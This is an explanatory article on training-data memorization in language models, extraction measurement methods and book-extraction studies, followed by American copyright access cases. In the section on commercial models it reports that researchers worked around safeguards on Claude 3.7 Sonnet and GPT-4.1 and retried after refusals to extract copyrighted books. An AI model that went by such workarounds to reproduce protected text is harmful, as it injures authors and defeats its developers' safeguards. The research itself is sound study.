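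Many models reproduce roughly 1% of their training data when prompted with about 50 tokens from it. That is about 100,000 times the share that the GPT-2 attack recovered. One explanation is that prompting with the source text makes models reproduce far more. Another is that the earlier attacks had already extracted a lot of training data, but nobody could check it against the originals.

To find out, Nasr and colleagues ran the older kind of attack on nine open models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorized text, and each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of different 50-token strings from its training data. The missing check therefore explained most of the gap. The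 result also shows that models can regurgitate passages when the prompt contains almost none of the text.

Discoverable extraction still has limitations. Only someone who already has the text can run the test, and it works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which reply to it. A single changed comma counts as a failure. The test also relies on one attempt with greedy decoding, which can be quite misleading about what users would see.

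### The chance of success in *n* attempts

If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the chance of producing the whole passage by sampling is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.61. If it gives every correct token 0.9, the chance falls to about 0.005, or about once in 194 attempts.

Let *q* be the chance of getting the passage in one attempt. The chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so to have a chance *p* of getting it at least once, a user needs

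$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

attempts. For an even chance at the 0.9 passage, that comes to 135 attempts, and for a 95% chance it is 580. The 0.99 passage needs only four attempts for a 95% chance.

Greedy decoding reproduces both passages perfectly because the correct token is always the most probable one. A greedy test therefore gives both a reproduction probability of 100%, although users would get one passage 61% of the time and the other 0.5% of the time.

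Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that users would see often. Suppose that in a 50-token passage, 49 of the correct tokens have a probability of 0.99, but the remaining one has 0.4 and a wrong token has 0.5 at that point. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, and the output departs from the passage. The test records a failure, although sampling would produce the passage about 24% of the time.

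*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a real example of this in Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding got 36 tokens right and then went wrong, because the next correct token was only the second most likely. With sampling, the model produced the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

One proposal measures extraction by *n* and *p* together, so that a passage counts as extractable if a user has at least a chance *p* of getting it within *n* attempts. A researcher can calculate this chance without making the attempts, by running the model once over the real text and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token. This takes no more computation than the greedy test. Researchers checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched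 it.

They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With enough sampled attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. But the share of emails that a user had at least a 50% chance of extracting approached the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts per email. For a 99.9% chance, it took more than 169. The greedy rate was therefore too high an estimate for someone who makes a few attempts and much too low for someone who makes many.

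The choice of measure can change which of two models looks worse. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data. When Hayes and colleagues allowed for sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts. A court that compared two products only on greedy results could therefore be wrong about which one reproduces more of its training data.

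A model allowed hundreds of thousands of attempts might produce almost anything, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from outside the training data as a negative control. After 500,000 attempts, with *p* set at 0.9, only 0.3% of those emails counted as extractable, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails.

Other researchers have since adopted the measure. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes it for exact matches. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that fill in a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

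### Nearly the same words

All of these calculations require an exact match. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B usually produces a version that differs from the original only in the spacing around a dash. The model's chance of writing something that close is 78%, yet an exact-match test doesn't count the passage as extracted.

A better test allows some differences. Researchers usually measure them by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. This is easy to compute for a single greedy output, but the probability that a model produces some near-verbatim version is very hard to compute, because it is the sum of the probabilities of every such version. Replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion possibilities.

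One could sample from the model and count the near matches, but Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculated that this takes about 100,000 samples per passage to measure a chance of one in a thousand reliably. Their cheaper method follows only the most promising continuations:

1. Give the model the real preceding text and list the 40 most probable next tokens.
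2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations so far, and extend each by its own 40 most probable tokens.
3. Cut the resulting 800 candidates back to the best 20, and repeat until the last token.
4. At the last token, keep all 800, discard any that are more than five edits from the original, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

This search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. It works because a memorized continuation must stay close to the model's most likely tokens, which is where the search looks. If a 50-token continuation has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being generated, its tokens must have an average probability of at least about 0.87, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's first choice. The search can still drop some near-verbatim versions along the way, so its result is a lower bound.

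The researchers compared the methods on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. For the probability method, they counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing it.

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

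The usual greedy, exact-match test found less than a quarter as much memorized text as the most inclusive test. Matches for passages from articles written after the model's training stayed near zero throughout, so coincidence alone does not explain the looser test's additional matches.

The difference was larger for *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper and colleagues could extract 4,324 overlapping passages of the novel from Llama 2 70B, but 1,606 of these counted as extractable only when near-verbatim copies were included. For 1,289 of them, the exact wording had zero probability under the sampling method, so a user could never get a perfect copy but would get an almost perfect one fairly often.

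Counting edits is still a crude way to compare two texts. Dropping the word "not" counts the same as dropping a comma, and a close paraphrase that shares few words with the original doesn't count as a match at all. But a model can make small errors and still have reproduced a passage. GPT-4 made several in its version of the taxi article.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The average share of a training set that a model can reproduce is a poor guide to how much it can reproduce of any particular book. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks, but it has memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

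*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* therefore tested books one at a time, using 14 models and 200 books from Books3. The study chose half the books at random and half by hand, with well-known titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. It took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters through each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. For each passage, it calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. It then measured coverage, which is how much of the book lay inside at least one passage that had a high enough probability.

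The next table gives coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | Chance of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
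| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If the threshold drops to one chance in a thousand, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96% of *Harry Potter*. Most books were much more like *Sandman Slim*. For both Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 1 65B, most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, although many had more than 10%. Popular books tended to have the highest coverage, but models of similar size could differ greatly on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B covered 4% and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 6%.

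The test supplies the real text before every passage, so 96% coverage does not mean that a user can ask for the book and receive 96% of it. Anyone who used the test to copy a book would already need at least half of its text, and might need up to 1,000 attempts for each passage without knowing which output was right.

The same researchers used a different method to extract the whole of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the opening line, generated 50 tokens at a time with beam search, and used its output as the next prompt. The resulting book scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the differences were mostly in formatting, with an occasional missing line. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers inserted the next chapter's number to keep it going. This hardly weakens the result, since a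 chapter number contains none of Rowling's prose. The researchers note that *Harry Potter* is an extreme case and that the results were different for most of the books they tested.

### Thirteen books and four commercial models

With an open model such as Llama, researchers can see the model's probabilities and choose how it generates text. Commercial chatbots don't allow most of this, and their developers add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted work. So one could argue that the results for open models didn't matter much for commercial products. In June 2025, the judges in two American cases, against Anthropic and Meta, noted that the authors suing had not presented compelling evidence of copying in the models' output.

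In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were in copyright, and most were chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, told it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. They first had to work around safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but did not need to at that stage for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

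Because they couldn't see any probabilities, they compared the output with the book directly. They looked for runs of identical words, joined runs separated by tiny differences, and threw away anything shorter than 100 words. The share of the book's words that survived, in the right order, was their score. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
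|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, although the last two are out of copyright. Most of the other attempts on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. As a negative control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models could continue even its opening. The models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance novel that had been available since long before then.

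The table isn't a reliable ranking of the models, because each figure comes from one run and Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which partly explains its 4.0%. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at the beginning of every chapter and retried after refusals. Their figures are best read as minimums for what each model had memorized.

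A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words because the novel is so long. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book, but it wrote scenes with the same characters and much the same events in different words. Near-verbatim measures don't count this kind of output, though a court might consider it in a copyright case.

### What it took to get the text out

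A prompt that gives only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and asks for the rest of the book tests something very different from a prompt that quotes half the book. Both can support a claim of memorization, but they provide different evidence about what a user is likely to receive. To interpret an extraction result, a reader needs to know how much of the source the prompt supplied, how many attempts the researchers made, and how much they spent.

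The amount of real text in the prompt can greatly change how much of a book a model reproduces. With 50 tokens of real text before each passage, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With 800 tokens, it covered nearly 80%. The model had memorized the same amount in both tests, but the longer quotation made the next words easier to predict, much as a person may remember the second verse of a song only after singing the first. The gains taper off as prompts get longer, and coverage of a 2025 novel that the model could not have seen stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice.

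Prompts can also supply the source without quoting it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers gave three commercial and open models extra training on novels and reported that the models could then reproduce up to 85–90% of books left out of that training. Cooper objects that each prompt contained a plot summary about half as long as the excerpt it was meant to produce, with the events in the same order. A capable model might rebuild some of the wording from the names and phrases in the summary. The study discarded matching stretches of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch cases where the model reassembles words scattered across a sentence. Cooper also disputes the study's use of very short matches.

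Cooper accepts that the study found some long, genuine passages, the longest about 460 words, and thinks that extra training could well reveal a lot of hidden memorization, but disputes the headline percentage. Cooper co-wrote most of the book studies described here, and so is judging this one partly by standards that Cooper helped to set. The point about the summaries doesn't depend on those standards, because anyone can see how much of the story the prompts gave away.

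The number of attempts matters because a model can memorize a passage without any realistic chance of producing it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, judging by how much more probable its passages were than those of a later Dan Brown novel. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% if near-verbatim copies counted. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would last nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

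They therefore proposed calling text "extractable" only if it passes two tests. The model must assign it a much higher probability than comparable text it wasn't trained on, and a stated procedure must be almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. This seems sensible, though someone still has to decide what number is realistic, and their figure of 100,000 was only an illustration. The result also depends on which methods of generating text are available. Beam search can sometimes produce in a single run a passage that sampling would produce once in a thousand attempts. People who download a model can use beam search, but people who use a chatbot usually can't.

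The cost of extracting a book gives a rough idea of whether anyone would bother. Nobody would pay $120 to get *Harry Potter* out of Claude when a paperback costs far less. But extracting three quarters of the book from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44, less than the price of a paperback. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not report its costs. Cooper estimates that generating the text for 81 books with GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, and says the result was scattered fragments that a reader would need the original to put in order.

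The effort needed to extract a text may also decide who is legally responsible. If a simple request produces a chapter, the case against the developer is strong. If a plaintiff's lawyer runs thousands of prompts to obtain one infringing paragraph, the lawyer looks more like the person who made the copy. OpenAI made this argument when it accused the New York Times of picking its examples from many attempts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to go further and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in some of these cases, though the prediction doesn't wholly favor them, since *Harry Potter* was quite easy to extract from Llama.

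However, counting one person's attempts can understate the problem for a popular product. Suppose a million people each give a chatbot the same opening words, and it continues them with a copyrighted passage 0.5% of the time, like the 0.9-per-token passage above. Each person would need 135 attempts for an even chance of seeing the passage. But if each tried only once, about 5,000 of them would receive it, and most would not know it was a copy.

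## Why models memorize, and how that differs from learning

Llama 3.1 70B has memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on both books in the same way. The likely cause is repetition. Fans quote *Harry Potter* all over the web, so the model probably processed many of its sentences repeatedly, much as radio listeners in 1963 kept hearing "He's So Fine".

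### Model size, copies and prompt length

Some of the researchers who had extracted text from GPT-2 later measured what makes memorization more likely. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on The Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. The researchers ran the usual greedy, exact-match test on about 500,000 passages from The Pile, with prompts of different lengths. Because heavily repeated text is rare, they deliberately included far more repeated passages than a random sample would contain.

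The rate of exact completion rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Each relationship was roughly log-linear, so multiplying any of these by a given factor added about the same number of percentage points each time. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points, so a doubling adds nearly 6. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but completed those with hundreds far more often.

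Larger models are better at guessing, but that can't explain why they complete more passages from their training data. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger versions of GPT-2 also didn't complete more passages than smaller ones.

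The percentages are high because the sample contained a lot of repeated text. On a random sample of The Pile, with a 950-token prompt, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of passages, the smallest completed 4%, and GPT-2 completed 2%.

A longer prompt only brings out more of what a model has already memorized, as it did with *Beloved*. Recall also depends on the starting point. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that models recall the beginning of a repeated excerpt much better than passages from elsewhere in it.

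### What later studies changed

Model size predicts memorization well within one family of models but poorly across families. Carlini and colleagues found that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, although OPT's training data overlapped heavily with The Pile. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. It confirmed the log-linear growth with size, but the families' memorization rates differed by as much as a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, reproduced nearly 10% of the passages tested. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set, though they think the total amount of text memorized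 went up.

Whether a model memorizes a text also depends on the kind of text. About three quarters of what the Pythia models memorized was code, mathematics or similarly rigid material. In most of the model families, ordinary prose made up a larger share of what the larger models memorized. In OLMo 1, that share was 10.6% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 15.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) similarly reports that sufficiently large models memorize structurally complex text less readily than simple text, at least when the text has only a moderate number of copies.

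All this makes it hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was simple or because it was common. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Hubble* by planting book passages, biographies and test questions in the training data of new models and choosing at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

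As expected, the larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a passage. But the same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, so memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the data. Wei and colleagues also planted passages from popular and unpopular out-of-copyright books. When the number of copies was equal, the smaller models memorized both kinds about equally well, and the larger ones memorized the popular books only slightly better. This is decent evidence for the suspicion about *Harry Potter*. Fame seems to matter mainly because people copy famous text more often.

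The answer also depended on how memorization was measured. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to raise its probability noticeably, but the model needed 16 copies before it reproduced such passages more often than unseen ones.

Models also forget. When Wei and colleagues planted the material only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized it. When they planted it only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured this forgetting in OLMo 2 by comparing a run that received an extra copy of each document with a control run that did not. The copy's effect fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further parameter updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The real decline was somewhat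 larger, because the first measurement came on average about 500 updates after the copy.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much of Pythia's memorization happens very early, before the model can generalize even in basic ways. But it also finds signs that repeated exposure helps models avoid forgetting. A model can retain text from the start of training to the end if that text keeps recurring.

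Larger models memorize after fewer repetitions, and it is not clear why. Having more parameters explains why a model can memorize more, but not why it memorizes faster. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random strings of 100 zeros and ones, which contain no pattern to learn. Larger models still memorized faster. Partway through training, the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones, and the models memorized the new set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation. A model gets better at memorizing with practice, and a larger model can improve more. These models had at most tens of millions of parameters, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in commercial systems.

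None of this lets a developer predict which passages a model will memorize, and *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) lists that prediction as an open problem. The pattern can't be entirely random, though, because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models from three companies had memorized the same regions of the same books.

### Removing duplicates

If copies cause memorization, removing repeated text before training, known as deduplication, should reduce it, and it does. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on the original data generated about ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. Carlini and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they prompted models with real passages. For text with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, deduplication cut the share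 reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference to text with more than about 100 copies, probably because the software had missed some of the copies.

Deduplication software mostly looks for exact matches, but copies of a text often differ slightly. Websites that transcribe song lyrics, for example, disagree about punctuation, line breaks and misheard words. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much these near-copies contribute to memorization. They planted artificial 100-token passages, along with altered versions, in the training data of four open models, and tested how well someone could tell from a model's probabilities that it had seen the original passage. They also worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

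| Change to the copy | Effect, as a fraction of one exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| A random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of token pairs in reversed order | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore cause more memorization than one exact copy. Paraphrases cause much less, and most of their effect seems to come from words they share with the original. The models were small and had already finished their main training, and Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

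Near-copies are also very common. Shilov and colleagues studied passages that appear about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a large training set whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that each passage also has about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, follow almost the same template. Even after removing every exact match of 50 tokens, about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits would remain for each passage. If each has at least 0.3 of the effect of an exact copy, together they have at least the effect of 750 exact copies. These passages were repeated unusually often, so a typical sentence will have far fewer near-copies.

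This also makes the earlier measurements less precise. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated passages in The Pile have at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed. A study that counts only exact copies will understate how often the model saw the passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat a near-copy of training text as training text when they test for memorization. They allow only small differences, because a looser measure would count some generalization as memorization.

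### Feldman's argument that learning requires some memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a program may have to memorize some of its data to learn well. Memorization may therefore be more than a side effect of repetition that developers could fix by removing the repeats. The argument concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels to examples, such as animal names to photographs.

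Feldman's argument starts from the observation that rare cases are common when taken together. Few photographs show an owl half hidden in a fir tree, but many show something equally unusual. Feldman assumes that a classifier often can't label a rare kind of photograph correctly until it has seen at least one, and that a single example doesn't reveal whether its kind will turn up again. The owl may be one of many, or it may be a fluke or a labelling mistake. A classifier that ignores one-off examples will miss the rare kinds that do return. Since it can't tell these from the flukes, it has to memorize the labels of both.

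Feldman calculated how much accuracy a model loses if it fails to fit examples that are the only one of their kind in the training data. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of example, the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% will be the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible classifier would be wrong about 15% of the time, and one that failed to fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

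Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They counted a label as memorized if models were much more likely to predict it correctly when the photograph was in their training data, a form of counterfactual memorization. Retraining once without each photograph would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of the data. Each photograph was therefore in the training data of about 1,400 models and absent from that of about 600.

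By this measure the models had memorized about 32% of the labels. Removing those photographs lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training photograph made a model much more likely to label a particular test photograph correctly. In most pairs the two photographs looked alike. The affected photographs made up 2.9% of the test set. Memorizing some photographs therefore helped the models label new ones, which is surprising on the older view that memorizing is the opposite of learning, but the effect was fairly small.

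*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested this theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

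Feldman's argument is easy to overextend in a copyright dispute. It shows that a program may need to memorize labels, and a label is usually a word or two. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a rare fact, such as the town where a minor poet was born, and copyright doesn't protect facts. A model can learn the fact without memorizing anyone's paragraph about it. Wei and colleagues trained some models on varied paraphrases of the planted biographies instead of exact copies, and those models could still supply the personal details. When given only a person's name, the larger one did better than its counterpart trained on many exact copies. Feldman's argument is stronger when the model has to learn the wording itself, as when a user asks for the text of a poem.

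### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models built like GPT-2 can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. To rule out generalization, they trained the models on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so skill with language doesn't help predict the next token. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each string takes 704.

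A model that has learned nothing about a string gives it a probability of one in 2⁷⁰⁴. A model that has memorized it perfectly gives it a probability of 1. For *N* strings of *S* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*, the information memorized is

$$N S \log_2 V + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(x_i)$$

where *P*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the trained model gives to string *i*. The first term is the information in the data, and the second, which is never positive, subtracts whatever the model still has to guess. Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset until this total stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings.

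They call the result a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Estimates also vary between studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to another family of models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, and Nguyen and colleagues estimated between 0.5 and 1. The researchers all agree that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

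Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have memorized most of its training data. But a 300-token lyric might need only about 900 bits, one part in 32 million of that capacity, if a model that had never seen the song would give each token a one-in-eight chance on average. An even share for 300 tokens would be about 0.6 bits, and a famous song could take about 1,500 times that without noticeably reducing the room for anything else. A model's total capacity therefore doesn't settle whether it memorized a particular song, just as knowing how many tunes a person can remember wouldn't settle whether George Harrison remembered "He's So Fine".

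Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text after removing every duplicate. Memorization grew with the amount of data until the models reached capacity, then fell as they learned general patterns instead. With enough text, they completed passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen. This is a good reason to doubt that models routinely memorize text they see once, but it is little evidence about text that is repeated often, such as a chorus that appears on hundreds of websites.

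### How one passage can be partly memorized

The same arithmetic shows why "memorizing model" and "generalizing model" are poor categories. For a hypothetical ten-token line from a song, guessing blindly from a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens would take 110 bits. A model trained on English text and many lyrics, but not this song, might need 40, and a model also trained on this song might need 5. General learning accounts for 70 bits of the second model's 105-bit improvement over guessing, and memory of the song for 35. If the next line is "I love you, baby", the model that wasn't trained on the song might need only 8 bits, which leaves little to memorize.

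A single model will therefore write one line mostly from memory and the next mostly from its general knowledge of songs, with no sign of the change in the output. A musicologist faces a similar problem with a tune that contains both a cliché and an unusual grace note.

Repeated exposure has much the same effect on people. Someone who hears a hit many times will remember more of it than someone who hears it once, and can often continue it from the opening line. People and models differ more in how they forget. By the end of training, the models that Wei and colleagues trained had forgotten text that appeared only early on, whereas most adults can still sing songs from their teens.

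People also tend to remember the gist of a story but not its wording, so they retell it in their own words. Songs are a partial exception, since tune and rhyme help people remember the words. The models that Shilov and colleagues tested memorized a passage much more from texts that shared its words than from texts that shared only its meaning. Someone who reads ten paraphrases of a scene will know the scene well, but a model trained on them gets only a little closer to reciting the original.

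## Access: proving that the work was seen

Songwriters can memorize only tunes they have heard, and models only text they were trained on, so anyone who alleges copying has to prove access. If the plaintiff has no direct proof, American courts generally accept either of two substitutes, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Woodland v. Hill* (2025). The plaintiff can show a chain of events linking the work to the defendant, such as a demo tape that went to the defendant's producer, or can show that the work circulated so widely that the defendant could easily have come across it. Both routes require a reasonable possibility of access, not just a "bare possibility".

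Courts have never fixed a number of copies that counts as wide circulation. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), the Seventh Circuit compared earlier rulings in which sales of 200,000 records and several nationwide broadcasts had been enough, but nearly 10,000 copies and some national performances had not. Other courts rejected claims over a home video that sold 17,000 copies and over a novel, allegedly copied by Jane Fonda, that sold fewer than 1,000. Yet a single that peaked at number 110 was enough for the jury in *Three Boys v. Bolton*.

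### When similarity stands in for access

Ronald Selle, an Illinois antique dealer with a master's degree in music education, wrote "Let It End" in one day in 1975. He played it two or three times around Chicago with his small band and sent a tape and sheet music to eleven music companies. Eight sent the material back and three never replied. In 1978 he was working in his yard when a teenager next door played the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", and Selle thought he recognized his own tune.

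Selle could not connect the Bee Gees to any of the eleven companies. His lawyers relied on a rule that lets a jury infer access when two works are so strikingly similar that only copying could explain the similarity. Their expert, Arrand Parsons, a professor of music theory at Northwestern University, testified that 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's first eight bars matched the Bee Gees' song in pitch and position, and that 14 notes in the last four bars matched in pitch. In his opinion, nobody could have written the two songs independently. Maurice Gibb of the Bee Gees then listened to a short excerpt of Selle's melody in court and identified it as "How Deep Is Your Love".

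The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Seventh Circuit agreed. The appeal judges held that striking similarity is only one piece of evidence about access, and that a plaintiff must also offer other evidence that makes access reasonably possible. They reasoned that if a composer admits to having kept a song under lock and key, no resemblance could show that somebody else had heard it. Selle's song had barely circulated. The Bee Gees also had a work tape from a January 1977 session near Paris, on which their song gradually takes shape, and Selle offered almost nothing to contradict it.

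The larger problem was that nobody had measured how similar unrelated pop songs tend to be. Reynolds, in *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism*, reports that under cross-examination it emerged that Parsons had never compared two popular songs before and did not know whether popular songs often resemble each other. He had listened to none of the eighteen Bee Gees albums that the band's lawyer named. The defence had also prepared a tape that mixed the disputed themes with passages from the Beatles' "From Me to You", Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and earlier songs by Barry Gibb, and the judges heard at least superficial similarities among them. A count of 24 matching notes means little without a count for unrelated songs, the equivalent of a negative control in machine learning. Maurice Gibb's mistake doesn't solve this problem. As Cronin points out, it confirms that the melodies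 are alike but is not evidence of access.

The judges also said that a similarity could be striking if the second work repeated an error in the first, an odd break in its rhythm, or a particularly intricate passage. Even differences could look suspicious if they seemed designed to hide copying. The grace note in "My Sweet Lord" fits their description of a striking similarity.

### Is posting a work online enough?

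Rodney Woodland, a freelance artist and model, posted semi-naked photographs of himself on Instagram. He sued the rapper Lil Nas X, whose legal name is Montero Hill, alleging that eight of Hill's Instagram photographs copied twelve of his. Woodland's posts at issue had received between 8 and 75 likes each, and he conceded that his pictures had not circulated widely, so he needed to show a chain of events linking them to Hill. He argued that Instagram's recommendation software would probably have shown Hill his pictures because they both posted similar material.

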